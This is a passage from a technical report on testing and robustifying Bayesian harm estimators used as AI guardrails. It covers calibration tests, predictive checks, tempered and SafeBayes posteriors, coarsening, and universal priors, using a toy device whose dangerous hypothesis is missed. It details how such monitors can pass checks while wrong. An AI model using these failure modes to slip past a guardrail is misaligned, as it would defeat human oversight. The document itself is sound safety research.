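If the developers simulated only one dataset from C and it had 30 anomalies, even a perfect sampler would return A in 59% of its draws. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior, so a disagreement with one known truth is hard to interpret. A sampler that never returned C in hundreds of draws on that dataset would be suspicious, but the developers would have to know what share of draws should return C.

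A sampler's errors can also cancel across datasets. It might overstate harm on datasets with many anomalies and understate it on datasets with few, leaving the ranks uniform overall. Modrák and colleagues prove that if a sampler gets the distribution of a test quantity wrong and still passes the test, the ranks must be uneven within some subset of the datasets. However, they had to construct such cases by hand and found few ways an unintentional mistake could produce one.

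### A sampler that ignores the data

One kind of cancellation is easy to produce by accident. Suppose a sampler ignores the readings and always returns hypotheses in the proportions of the prior, 49% A, 49% B and 2% C. Its harm estimate is 0.26 for every device. The ranks are still uniform, because $\tilde H$ also comes from the prior and its predicted harm has the same distribution as the draws' predicted harm. Several earlier papers treated this as an unavoidable weakness of SBC.

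Modrák and colleagues show that it comes from the choice of test quantity. They recommend adding quantities that depend on the data, especially the likelihood. The true hypothesis usually fits its own dataset better than about half of this sampler's draws and ties with most of the rest, so nearly all the likelihood ranks fall in the upper half. A few dozen simulations are enough to show this pattern.

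In their own experiment, with a model that had two unknown means, the likelihood exposed a sampler that simply returned the prior within a handful of simulations, and one that ignored one of three observations within about 20. When a sampler ignored one of 20 observations, the likelihood of the full dataset showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the ignored observation alone revealed the problem fairly quickly. An estimator that overlooked a single entry in an engineer's log would be hard to catch without a test quantity specific to that entry.

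They also prove that for any wrong posterior, some data-dependent quantity reveals the error, given unlimited simulations. The quantity in their proof is the ratio of the exact posterior to the sampler's, which nobody can calculate without the exact posterior. In practice, they suggest testing the individual parameters, the likelihood and a few quantities tied to the purpose of the analysis, which for a guardrail means predicted harm. Testing more quantities raises the chance of a false alarm.

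### Calibration conditional on the observed data

Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, focus the test on the analyst's actual dataset by treating the posterior given the real data as a new prior. The analyst runs the sampler on the real data, picks one of the hypotheses it draws, simulates new data from that hypothesis and runs the sampler again on the real and simulated data together. If the sampler is exact, the rank of the original draw among the new ones should again be uniformly distributed.

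One experiment used a model with 50 groups of five observations, written in two mathematically equivalent ways. Ordinary SBC with 500 simulations found nothing wrong with either version. Posterior SBC showed that the sampler was biased for one version conditional on one dataset, and clearly biased for the other version conditional on another dataset. A third experiment tested neural networks that infer from response times and brain recordings how people make decisions. Ordinary SBC gave satisfactory results, but posterior SBC on either of two real datasets showed that one network was badly wrong about a parameter for the time people take to process what they see.

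For the device in case two, an exact sampler would draw C in about 406 of 1,000 repetitions, compared with 20 under ordinary SBC. But the draws have to come from the sampler under test, so if it never returns C, every repetition starts from A. The developers then simulate 100 more readings from A, and the sampler returns A again. Since all the draws tie, the ranks are uniform and the faulty sampler passes.

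Säilynoja and colleagues think a biased sampler is very unlikely to remain consistent when more data arrive. This is reasonable for the biases they study, such as a sampler that explores a narrow region badly. But a sampler that always leaves out C and weighs A and B correctly performs exact inference for a prior that contains only A and B, so it remains consistent. Posterior SBC would detect the omission only if the sampler missed C on some datasets and found it on others. Säilynoja and colleagues say that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the result.

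In one of their examples, a model of lynx and hare populations, the posterior had a narrow mode with most of the probability and a broad mode with very little. Chains started at random sometimes got stuck in the broad mode, so they started the chains in the narrow one, and posterior SBC then showed no problem. Leaving out the broad mode has little effect on estimates of animal populations, but it would be harder to justify in a guardrail if that mode predicted harm.

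Modrák and colleagues mention restricting SBC to simulated datasets that resemble the data of interest, which focuses the test on the real data without relying on the sampler. For the device, the developers could simulate about 234,000 datasets from the prior and keep only those with exactly 30 anomalies. About 1,000 would remain, and about 406 of them would come from C, so the sampler's failure to return C would be obvious. Simulating readings takes little compute, and the sampler has to run only on the datasets that remain. With richer data, though, almost no simulated dataset will match the real one exactly, so the developers have to decide what counts as close enough.

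### Tests on the actual posterior

Other tests compare the sampler's output with the posterior for the real readings. The most reliable is to calculate prior times likelihood for every hypothesis and divide each result by the total, which gives the exact posterior and allows the sampler's total variation distance from it to be calculated. This works for small classes, such as causal graphs with five variables, because a computer can easily score all 29,281 of them. A sampler that passes on five variables may still miss an isolated hypothesis among the far more numerous graphs with 13.

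For larger classes, the developers can run Markov chains on the real readings for a long time. They usually start several chains in different places and calculate R-hat, a statistic that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. If every chain settles on A, R-hat indicates no problem. Säilynoja and colleagues cite an example in which R-hat failed to detect a bias even with very long chains. The developers can also start each chain at a hypothesis drawn from the prior, but if C has a prior of 0.02, they need about 150 chains for a 95% chance that at least one starts there. If a chain stays at C, they can compare scores directly and find that C is 0.68 times as probable as A.

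Importance weights, which divide each draw's score by the sampler's probability of producing it, offer a cheaper test. For an exact sampler all the weights are equal. Analysts summarize how uneven the weights $w_i$ are with the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the number of draws when the weights are equal and falls towards 1 when one draw dominates. If every draw is A, the weights are equal and the effective sample size is as high as it can be. Suppose the sampler produces C once in a million draws. When C finally appears, its weight is about 680,000 times A's, and the effective sample size drops from a million to about 6. Until then the diagnostic shows nothing wrong. The developers can get the same warning without waiting if somebody suggests C, because they can calculate its weight directly.

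Researchers who train GFlowNets often use simpler measures, such as the number of high-scoring objects found during training. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) argue that these measures can be misleading. One of them, called accuracy, divides the average score of the network's draws by the average score under a correct sampler and caps the result at 1. In case two, A scores higher than C, so a network that returns only A has a ratio of about 1.15 and therefore perfect accuracy.

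They also prove that the same imbalance can do more damage at an early choice than at a late one, so a small average loss does not guarantee a small error in the final distribution. They propose instead a measure called flow consistency in subgraphs, which averages the network's error over random parts of the space of objects. In their experiments, it closely tracked the total error and needed up to a thousand times less computation.

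A test of this kind can find C only if it examines a subset that includes C. In a subset that contained both A and C, the scores would imply a split of 59 to 41, while the network would give almost all the probability to A. If there were a million hypotheses and each random subset contained 100, only one subset in 10,000 would include C.

| Test | Can it reveal C if the sampler has never returned C? |
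|---|---|
| Scoring every hypothesis | Yes, but only for small classes |
| SBC | Yes, if the prior supplies enough simulations from C |
| SBC on simulations that match the real data | Yes, if enough simulations match |
| Posterior SBC | No, if the sampler leaves out C consistently |
| Long Markov chains | Only if a chain starts at C or reaches it |
| Importance weights of the sampler's draws | No |
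| Error on random subsets | Only if a subset includes C |

The tests that can find C take hypotheses from a source other than the sampler, such as the prior or a complete list. They can find C only if it is in the class.

### Comparing the model with the real readings

A posterior predictive check tests the model. The developers draw hypotheses from the posterior, simulate a new dataset from each, and see whether the real data is unusual among them. In case one, all the draws are A, and A has a probability of about 0.011 of producing 30 or more anomalies in 100 readings. If the developers investigate anything below 0.05, they will investigate this result.

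More data strengthen the check's warning against A, even as A's posterior probability rises. With 1,000 readings, the probability of 300 or more anomalies under A is less than one in a trillion.

Säilynoja and colleagues note that the check uses the data twice, once to fit the model and once to test it, which can make it too lenient. A model with an adjustable anomaly rate would move to 0.3 and pass easily. The result also depends on which feature the developers compare. If they looked only at whether anomalies came in clusters, A would pass, because its readings, like the real ones, are independent.

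### Why the sampler has to be tested first

The predictive check relies on draws from the sampler, so a faulty sampler can cause a false warning or hide a real problem. For the device, the probabilities are:

| Situation | Sampler's draws | Probability of 30 or more anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Case one, exact inference | A | 0.011 |
| Case one, faulty sampler | 75% A, 25% B | 0.26 |
| Case two, sampler that misses C | A | 0.011 |
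| Case two, exact inference | 59% A, 41% C | 0.22 |

The check gives the same warning in cases one and two, although C is already in the class in case two. Developers who took the warning as proof of a missing hypothesis would look for new hazards when they needed to repair the sampler. After the repair, the probability rises to 0.22 and the warning disappears. In case one, a sampler that wrongly returned B in a quarter of its draws would make the check pass, because B produces 30 or more anomalies almost every time. The sampler error would hide the model error, and the warning would appear only after the developers fixed the sampler.

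A sampler can also miss a hypothesis and still pass the predictive check. In *Simulation-Based Inference*, Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) give the example of inferring the angle of a throw from the distance the ball travelled. A distance of 13 metres fits both a low angle and a high one. A sampler that returned only low angles would reproduce the distance correctly and pass the check. Simulation-based calibration would detect the error, because every draw would be below the true angle whenever the simulated throw was high. If only high throws could hit a power line, the sampler would put the probability of hitting it at zero, and the predictive check would not reveal the mistake.

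The two results together suggest what to do next:

| SBC | Predictive check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Repair the code or the sampler, then repeat the check. The warning may disappear, as in case two. |
| Fails | Passes | Repair the code or the sampler, then repeat the check. The pass may have been an accident. |
| Passes | Fails | Test the sampler on the real readings. If it passes, look for a missing hypothesis, as in case one. |
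| Passes | Passes | Neither test has found an error, but the harm estimate may still be wrong. |

The extra test in the third row is necessary because SBC uses only simulated data. If C's prior were 0.0001, the sampler could miss C, pass SBC and fail the predictive check, exactly as if C were missing from the prior. A network can also pass SBC but give wrong estimates on real data unlike its simulations. Running long Markov chains on the real readings, or restricting SBC to simulations that match those readings, would help rule out both problems.

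If the sampler also passes these tests, the warning probably comes from an error in the model. The misfit narrows the possible explanations for the readings, but it does not identify the missing hypothesis or narrow the range of harm that hypothesis could involve.

### A rival that predicts the same data

Suppose the developers respond to the warning by adding hypothesis E, a harmless fault with an anomaly rate of 0.3 and a harm probability of 0.001. The true hypothesis is still C, which has the same anomaly rate but a harm probability of 0.9, and it is still missing from the prior. After 1,000 readings, E has nearly all the posterior probability. The sampler is exact, so SBC passes. E produces 300 or more anomalies about half the time, so the predictive check passes too. The harm estimate is 0.001, and the guardrail lets the device run.

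No test based on the readings can reveal this error. Every possible sequence of readings has the same probability under C as under E, so any such test is equally likely to raise an alarm whichever is true. If the developers set a test to raise false alarms for 5% of devices with fault E, it will also raise an alarm for only 5% of devices with hazard C. A cleverer test quantity or more readings would not change this.

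With the same pair of hypotheses, the error is easier to detect when only the sampler is at fault. Suppose C and E are both in the class, and the sampler returns E whenever it should return C. SBC would still pass if the test quantity were the likelihood, because C and E always have the same likelihood. But if the test quantity were predicted harm, every simulation from C would get the top rank, and with enough of them SBC would fail. The developers can run those simulations because the prior contains C.

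If the prior does not contain C, they need data that C and E predict differently. These could be records of harm, or a new measurement such as the temperature inside the device, if the hazard would heat it and the harmless fault would not. But to choose a useful measurement, someone has to suspect that the fault might be dangerous.

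## Generalized, tempered and SafeBayes posteriors

Developers can learn from a failed predictive check that their model is wrong without learning which hypothesis to add. Statisticians have proposed several ways to keep the existing hypotheses but change how the data update them, such as giving the data less weight or replacing the likelihood with another measure of fit. Either change can reduce false certainty about the hypotheses on the list. In case one, either can raise B's probability, but C's stays at zero because all these methods still multiply the prior, which is zero for C.

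### Giving the data less weight

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, which statisticians call the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(H \mid D) \propto P(H)\,P(D \mid H)^{\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta = 0$ the posterior is the same as the prior. Values in between shrink every difference in log-likelihood. If $\eta = 0.1$, A's lead over B after 100 readings falls from 15.56 nats to 1.56. B's probability rises to 0.17 and the harm estimate to 0.088, so the guardrail stops the device. This learning rate makes 100 readings count as 10, so the estimate is the same as the one ordinary Bayes gave for 10 readings with 3 anomalies.

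The table gives the harm estimate in case one when 30% of the readings are anomalous.

| Learning rate | 100 readings | 1,000 readings | 10,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.088 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.088 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With any fixed learning rate above zero, the posterior still concentrates on A as readings accumulate. At zero, the readings have no effect and the estimate is the prior average.

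Tempering is the right correction when the data contain less information than the model assumes. In the earlier example of anomalies in bursts, a learning rate of 0.1 would count each block of ten identical readings once and restore the coverage of the 95% credible interval to about 95%. In the fair coin example, the same rate would reduce the false odds after 53 heads in 100 tosses from 729 to 1 to 1.9 to 1.

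In case one the readings are independent, so tempering only makes the estimator more cautious in general. Suppose A is true and 20 of the 100 readings are anomalous. With $\eta = 0.1$ the harm estimate is 0.018, and the guardrail stops a harmless device. A learning rate between about 0.12 and 0.26 would let this device run and still stop the one with 30 anomalies. After 1,000 readings the range would be about 0.012 to 0.026. The developers could not deliberately choose a rate in either range without already knowing that the second device was dangerous.

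### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, allow any loss $\ell(H, D)$ that measures how badly a hypothesis does on the data:

$$P(H \mid D) \propto P(H)\,e^{-w\,\ell(H, D)}.$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the data count relative to the prior. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, $w$ is the learning rate, and $w = 1$ gives Bayes' rule.

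Their argument treats the choice of a posterior as a decision. The analyst wants a distribution $Q$ over hypotheses that has a low expected loss but stays close to the prior, and so minimizes

$$w\sum_H Q(H)\,\ell(H, D) + \sum_H Q(H) \ln\frac{Q(H)}{P(H)}.$$

This sum equals the KL divergence from $Q$ to the posterior above, plus a constant, so it is smallest when $Q$ is that posterior. The second term, the KL divergence from $Q$ to the prior, is the penalty for moving away from the prior. Bissiri and colleagues show that this penalty must be a KL divergence if updating on two batches of data in turn is to give the same result as updating on both at once.

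The result describes beliefs about which hypothesis has the smallest expected loss, a question that makes sense even if every hypothesis is false. The analyst can therefore choose a loss that concerns only the quantity of interest and leave the rest of the data unmodelled.

This could help a harm estimator that has some records of harm. Suppose the developers in case one have 1,000 readings and the results of 20 contained tests, 18 of them harmful. The tests favour B by 110 nats, but the readings favour A by 156, so ordinary Bayes still puts the probability of harm at 0.001. A loss that counted only the test results would give B nearly all the probability and raise the estimate to 0.5. Without the tests, the developers could not calculate such a loss.

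They would also have to choose $w$. In a 2013 preprint of the same title, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker offer several methods without recommending one over the others. For example, the analyst can treat the prior as worth a certain number of observations, or choose $w$ so that credible intervals match confidence intervals.

### A regression that moves to worse models

Grünwald and van Ommen showed that standard Bayes can have trouble finding even the best hypothesis in a wrong class. Their experiments used linear regression, which predicts an outcome $Y$ from explanatory variables:

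$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_1 + \dots + \beta_p X_p + \varepsilon.$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed, and the model assumes that its variance is the same for every observation. Each candidate model used the first $p$ variables, with $p$ ranging from 0 to 50. The prior favoured small models, though a uniform prior gave indistinguishable results.

In the simulated data, only the first four variables affected the outcome, each with a coefficient of 0.1. Each observation depended on a simulated coin toss. On heads, all the variables and the outcome were exactly zero. On tails, the variables came from a standard normal distribution and the noise had a variance of 1/20. The noise variance therefore averaged 1/40 but differed between observations, which statisticians call heteroskedasticity.

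The points at zero look helpful because they lie exactly on the true regression line. The class also contains a hypothesis with the right four coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, which is the closest in the class to the true distribution in KL divergence. It predicts the right average outcome everywhere, and its noise variance equals its actual average squared error.

Standard Bayes did not find the best hypothesis at moderate sample sizes. As observations accumulated, the posterior moved to models with more and more variables and to poor coefficients within them. Its squared prediction error was about three times that of the best hypothesis until about 100 observations, and it overestimated its accuracy. It recovered eventually, but far more slowly with 100 candidate variables than with 50. When the noise actually had the same variance everywhere, standard Bayes did very well with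 either number of variables.

Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that the posterior would never recover with unlimited variables, but they have not proved it. They admit they chose the data to cause trouble. With another common prior, standard Bayes worked when half the points were easy but failed when the share was slightly higher. The problem was smaller but did not disappear when the easy points varied slightly instead of all being exactly zero.

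### Hypercompression

The posterior average has a low log loss even when every hypothesis is wrong, and here it was more than 30 nats ahead of the best single hypothesis after about 90 observations. If the model and prior had been right, the probability of such a lead would have been less than $e^{-30}$, or about one in ten trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter code for the data.

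The average's advantage came from the easy points. When all the variables are zero, their coefficients have no effect, so the hypotheses nearly agree and their average makes a narrow prediction around zero. Elsewhere the hypotheses disagree and the average is wide. Its width therefore changes with the noise, which no single hypothesis in the class allows. Bayes' rule weights a model by how well this average predicts, so a large model can get the most weight even though nearly all the hypotheses in it predict the outcome badly.

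This can happen only if some blend of hypotheses is closer to the truth than any one of them, which Grünwald and van Ommen call bad misspecification. Case one meets this condition, since a blend of 75% A and 25% B predicts the readings perfectly. But the condition does not guarantee hypercompression, and in case one the posterior soon concentrates on A.

They also explain why a small learning rate restores convergence. Let $P^*$ be the true process and $H^*$ the KL-closest hypothesis, and replace each hypothesis $H$ with

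$$P^*(x)\left(\frac{P(x \mid H)}{P(x \mid H^*)}\right)^{\eta}.$$

If $\eta$ is small enough, these values sum to at most 1 for every hypothesis, and assigning any remainder to an outcome that never occurs lets us treat them as probabilities. For $H^*$ the fraction is 1, so the new model contains the true process. When we apply Bayes' rule to the new model, the factors $P^*(x)$ and $P(x \mid H^*)$ cancel, leaving the tempered posterior of the old model. The usual convergence results for correct models then apply.

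For the device, $H^*$ is A, and the condition for B is

$$0.3 \times 3^{\eta} + 0.7 \times 0.5^{\eta} \le 1.$$

It holds for learning rates up to about 0.42. At those rates, the posterior is guaranteed to converge on A, the hypothesis that gives the wrong harm estimate.

### How SafeBayes chooses the learning rate

The largest safe learning rate depends on the unknown truth, so Grünwald and van Ommen estimate a suitable one from the data with a method called SafeBayes. It takes the observations in order and tries each candidate $\eta$. Before each observation, it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier ones. It then calculates the log loss that a hypothesis drawn from this posterior would incur on average, and selects the $\eta$ with the smallest total:

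$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_H P_\eta(H \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\left[-\ln P(x_i \mid H)\right].$$

SafeBayes averages the log losses of the individual hypotheses, whereas the ordinary log loss averages their predictions before taking the logarithm. Poor hypotheses can make a good prediction when averaged, but each has a high loss on its own. The SafeBayes total is therefore small only if the posterior favours hypotheses that predict well individually. A second version uses the loss of the single hypothesis whose parameters are the posterior averages.

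In the experiments, both versions of SafeBayes chose among 25 learning rates between 1/256 and 1. They soon settled on models with four variables and consistently chose learning rates below 1. They needed about twice as many observations to reach a given accuracy as in the experiment with the correct model. This is roughly as expected, since half the points contained little information. In a similar test that fitted polynomial curves to 100 points, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4.

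Choosing $\eta$ by the ordinary log loss did not work, because hypercompression lowers that loss. Putting a prior on $\eta$ and averaging over it failed in the same way.

When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes in the main experiment. In a second experiment, which always used all 50 variables, it did better even with the correct model, because the real coefficients were much smaller than the prior implied. Grünwald and van Ommen also cite a preliminary study of temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London, in which SafeBayes substantially outperformed standard Bayes.

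### Problems that SafeBayes leaves unsolved

Grünwald and van Ommen write in *Supplementary material of "Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models"* that a smaller learning rate can prevent hypercompression. It can also prevent a milder version that occurs even in correct models, where the average over the posterior predicts well but the posterior does not concentrate on good hypotheses. It does not help if the prior gives too little probability to the neighbourhood of the best hypothesis. A hypothesis with a prior of zero is the extreme case.

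Adjusting the learning rate also doesn't help if the best hypothesis by log loss is the wrong one for the task. For example, someone who wants to minimize absolute error should predict the median, but the standard linear model leads to the mean at any learning rate. The analyst can instead replace the likelihood with a loss for absolute error. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open what to do if the analyst has several tasks and a different hypothesis is best for each.

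The device has this second problem, because A predicts the readings best but predicts harm very badly. Over 100 readings from the true process, the SafeBayes total would exceed A's log loss by about 2 nats on average with $\eta = 1$ and by about 5 nats with $\eta = 0.1$. SafeBayes would therefore tend to choose $\eta = 1$, which is ordinary Bayes and concentrates on A fastest, and the harm estimate would stay at 0.001.

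Grünwald and van Ommen also suggest using SafeBayes as a diagnostic, because a learning rate well below 1 indicates that something is wrong with the model. In case one, SafeBayes would usually give no such warning, although the predictive check does. They also stress that lowering the learning rate does not improve the model itself.

The theory behind SafeBayes also has gaps. The main convergence proof requires a limit on how much the hypotheses' probabilities for any outcome can differ, and it applies to an average of the posteriors from all sample sizes so far, not to the final posterior. The chosen learning rate depends on the order of the data, even when that order is meaningless.

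### Measuring fit with another divergence

Standard Bayes penalizes a hypothesis heavily for giving low probability to something that happened. Under a normal hypothesis with a variance of 1, a reading ten standard deviations from the mean has a log loss of about 51 nats, as much as 36 typical readings combined. A few outliers can therefore determine which hypothesis gets the most posterior probability. Jewson and colleagues propose keeping the model but fitting it with a divergence that gives outliers less influence. They use the general update of Bissiri and colleagues, with a loss derived from the chosen divergence.

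One option is the density power divergence. In its simplest setting, the loss of hypothesis $H$ on a reading $x$ is

$$\ell(H, x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z P(z \mid H)^2 - P(x \mid H),$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous readings. For the normal hypothesis, the best and worst possible readings now differ by only 0.4. Earlier Bayesian work justified replacing the KL divergence by showing that some alternatives behave like it when the model is correct. Jewson and colleagues object that this gives no reason to use them when the model is wrong. In their version, the analyst decides which kind of closeness matters and then updates beliefs about the hypothesis that is closest in that sense.

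For the device, this loss gives A a lead of 8 nats over B after 100 readings, because A's anomaly rate of 0.2 is nearer to 0.3 than B's rate of 0.6. The resulting harm estimate is 0.0012. Jewson and colleagues also accept that rare outcomes matter when losses are unbounded, as in gambling. A guardrail against catastrophes is closer to that situation than to the everyday decisions for which they recommend giving less attention to the tails.

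### Allowing for small errors in the data

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, assume that one of the hypotheses would describe a set of ideal data, and that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version. They therefore condition on the ideal data being close to the observed data instead of identical to them. The allowed KL divergence between the two is itself uncertain, with a mean of $1/\alpha$. For coin tosses, and so for the device's readings, the resulting coarsened posterior is almost the same as a tempered one with

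$$\eta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + n}.$$

The learning rate falls as the number of observations $n$ grows, so the data never count for more than $\alpha$ observations and the posterior never becomes certain.

Their first example tests whether a coin is fair when corruption might shift the share of heads by about 0.02, which gives $\alpha = 1{,}250$. If the recorded tosses show heads with probability 0.51, standard Bayes eventually rejects the fair coin, while the coarsened posterior still favours it. If the probability is 0.56, both reject it once there are enough tosses. In another example, the data come from two groups with skewed distributions, but the model assumes each group is normal. Standard Bayes keeps adding groups as the data grow, while the coarsened posterior settles on two.

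*Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors* uses tempering for a similar purpose, in models of DNA mutations where the number of underlying patterns is unknown. In *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, Lai (2026) found that coarsening works well in many settings but can fail in simple ones. Choosing the tolerance can also require dozens of Markov chain sampler runs, and coarsening has no formal guarantee of finding the right model.

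The developers would have to decide how much corruption to allow if they used coarsening in case one. A's divergence from the true readings is 0.028 nats. If they happened to set the mean allowed corruption to that value, the harm estimate would be 0.009 after 100 readings and 0.003 after 1,000, so the guardrail would let the device run. With a mean of 0.04 nats, the guardrail would stop the device however many readings arrived.

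But the device's readings are not corrupted. The ten anomalies beyond the 20 that A predicts are the only sign of hazard C, and coarsening treats them as tolerable error in the data. Coarsening weakens the evidence for A over B, but it also makes A's poor fit look acceptable.

### Whether the learning rate matters for prediction

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that, under certain conditions, every learning rate in a fixed range above zero gives nearly the same predictions once there are enough data for the posterior to concentrate. This holds whether or not the model is correct.

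They illustrated this by estimating the mean of a normal distribution from 1,000 simulated datasets, with learning rates from 0.01 to 100. Over most of that range, the distance between the predictions and the truth barely changed. Choosing the rate by cross-validation was unstable. With few observations, it mostly picked either zero, which ignores the data, or infinity, which ignores the prior. Small samples can still benefit from tempering, and in an example with yes-or-no outcomes, the learning rate made some difference even at 100 observations.

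These results are compatible with those of Grünwald and van Ommen. The proof by McLatchie and colleagues assumes that the posterior concentrates around the best hypothesis at every learning rate in the range. In the regression with easy points, the standard posterior was still far from the best hypothesis at the sample sizes where SafeBayes helped most. The theorem also doesn't cover coarsened posteriors, because they never concentrate. In case one, the theorem describes the device well, since every fixed learning rate above zero eventually leads to an estimate of 0.001.

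McLatchie and colleagues also conclude that tempering cannot correct predictions that are badly calibrated because the model is wrong. The tempered posterior converges on the best hypothesis in the class, which is itself badly calibrated. They mention a proposal to temper the hypotheses' predictions as well as the posterior. With $\eta = 0.1$ and the probabilities rescaled to add up to one, this would raise A's harm probability from 0.001 to about 0.33. The guardrail would then stop the device, but it would also stop every harmless device with fault A.

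### The ceiling set by the class

The estimate is a weighted average of the hypotheses' harm probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. In case one the largest is B's 0.5, so no learning rate, loss, divergence or tolerance that only changes the weights can bring the estimate to the true 0.9. With equal priors and a learning rate between 0 and 1, the estimate is at most 0.25, because the readings favour A.

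An estimate of 0.25 still stops the device, since the threshold is 0.01. As with stacking, though, this works only because B predicts harm. Tempering can restore uncertainty about which listed hypothesis is right, but this helps the guardrail only if one of them predicts enough harm.

### Raising the temperature to explore

Samplers often use the same formula to move between modes more easily, since raising the temperature flattens the target distribution. A higher temperature corresponds to a smaller power, although McLatchie and colleagues use "temperature" for the power itself. Miller and Dunson note that Markov chains will typically mix faster on a tempered likelihood, but this is a side benefit for them because they want the tempered posterior itself. A developer who tempers only to explore wants the original posterior and has to correct the draws afterwards.

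In case two with $\eta = 0.1$, tempering weakens the evidence for C, the true hypothesis, so the tempered posterior gives C a probability of 0.043 and the harm estimate is 0.12. If a sampler produces draws in these proportions, the developer can weight each draw by its likelihood to the power 0.9, which restores C's probability to 0.41 and the estimate to 0.37.

Flattening only the likelihood is also a poor way to look for C, because it moves the target towards the prior, where C has a probability of only 0.02. If the sampler flattens the prior as well, C's share of the target is 0.44, but the sampler still has to reach C.

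In case one, exploring at any temperature would find only A and B, and the corrected harm estimate would be 0.001 again.

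## Whether universal or natural-language hypothesis spaces remove the problem

Changing the weights on A and B cannot bring C into the estimate in case one. The developers could instead choose a class so large that it leaves nothing out, such as all computer programs or everything people can write in words, mathematics and code. That class would include C, but C's prior could be too small to matter, or the sampler might still never produce C.

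### A prior over every program

Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind in 1964. It uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes feeding such a machine a random program written by coin flips, so that a particular program of $L$ bits has probability $2^{-L}$. Programs can use further coin flips while they run, so the class covers random processes as well as deterministic ones.

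For a program $H$ of $L$ bits, the earlier limit on the estimator's total log loss becomes

$$-\ln m(D) \le -\ln P(D \mid H) + L \ln 2.$$

Now suppose a program of length $L^*$ generates the data. Averaging over the data it could produce gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[D(P^*_i \,\|\, m_i)\right] \le L^* \ln 2,$$

where $P^*_i$ and $m_i$ are the true and predicted distributions of observation $i$, given the earlier ones. The limit on the right does not grow with the number of observations. If the true program has 1,000 bits, the predictions lose at most 693 nats in total, on average, however long the data continue. Getting the probability of an event wrong by more than 0.1 costs at least 0.02 nats, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 35,000.

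Demski and Garrabrant point out that the first inequality holds even if the world is not computable, because it compares the estimator with every computable predictor. But neither inequality limits when the errors occur. Assigning harm a probability of 0.001 when the true probability is 0.9 adds 5.9 nats to the expected log loss, so a bound of 693 nats allows more than 100 such mistakes.

The limits do not cover harm the estimator has not observed. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability (the assumption that the true process is in the hypothesis class), estimates of unobserved quantities and causes may be bad even when predictions have bounded loss.

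### LawZero's case for a realizable class

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues makes realizability a formal condition (Requirement 3.11), under which the class must contain at least one correct causal model. A model is correct if conditioning the prior on it gives the true distribution over everything the system represents, including which statements enter the dataset.

They support the requirement by pointing to the generality of the language. A causal model can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, though the prior favours short descriptions. They also rely on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a universal computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure. They argue that the language can therefore express every known scientific model.

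This is a good answer to the worry that the builders might choose too narrow a family of formulas. Hypothesis C needs only an anomaly rate and a harm probability, and any general language can express those. But the thesis is about what procedures can compute, and it does not establish that nature follows a computable procedure. Even if a language can express every known scientific model, it is possible that none of them is right, or even close enough for a harm estimator.

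The paper also requires every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable, on the grounds that the laws of nature do not change over time. This is plausible for physics, but a new kind of machine may fail in a way that has no past counterpart at the level where engineers describe it. The hypothesis would then be longer, because it would have to build the failure out of more basic mechanisms.

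### The cost of a long description

Suppose the true hypothesis is 300 bits longer than its best rival and predicts each observation better by 0.01 nats on average. Its log prior is $300 \ln 2 \approx 208$ nats lower, so the two hypotheses reach equal posterior probability after about 20,800 observations.

C gains faster on A, at 0.028 nats per reading. If C were 300 bits longer than A, the guardrail would stop the device after about 7,200 readings. Each extra kilobyte in C's description would delay the stop by about 200,000 readings. A universal prior therefore turns case one's model error into a data error, in the terms of the earlier division. Enough readings would remove that error, but after only 100 the harm estimate is still 0.001.

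Bengio suggests shortening many descriptions by letting the hypothesis language cite existing scientific papers and encyclopedia entries. A known theory then needs little more than its reference. Picking one document out of a million takes about 20 bits. If C appeared in one of them and its description was only 20 bits longer than A's, C would become as probable as A after about 490 readings. Citation would not shorten the description of an undocumented hazard in this way.

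Long descriptions cause more trouble for the 2024 harm bound, which requires $\alpha$ to be below $\delta$ times the prior of the truth. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a prior of $2^{-300}$, $\alpha$ must be below about $2.5 \times 10^{-92}$. Another program could copy A but add that leaving the device running this time will certainly cause harm. If the addition takes 100 bits, the copy's posterior is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$ times A's. Earlier readings can't change that ratio, because both programs predict the same readings. The copy therefore stays in the credible set and raises the harm bound to 1.

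A universal class contains such a program for every proposed action, so the guardrail would block everything. A larger $\alpha$ would exclude these programs but could also exclude C.

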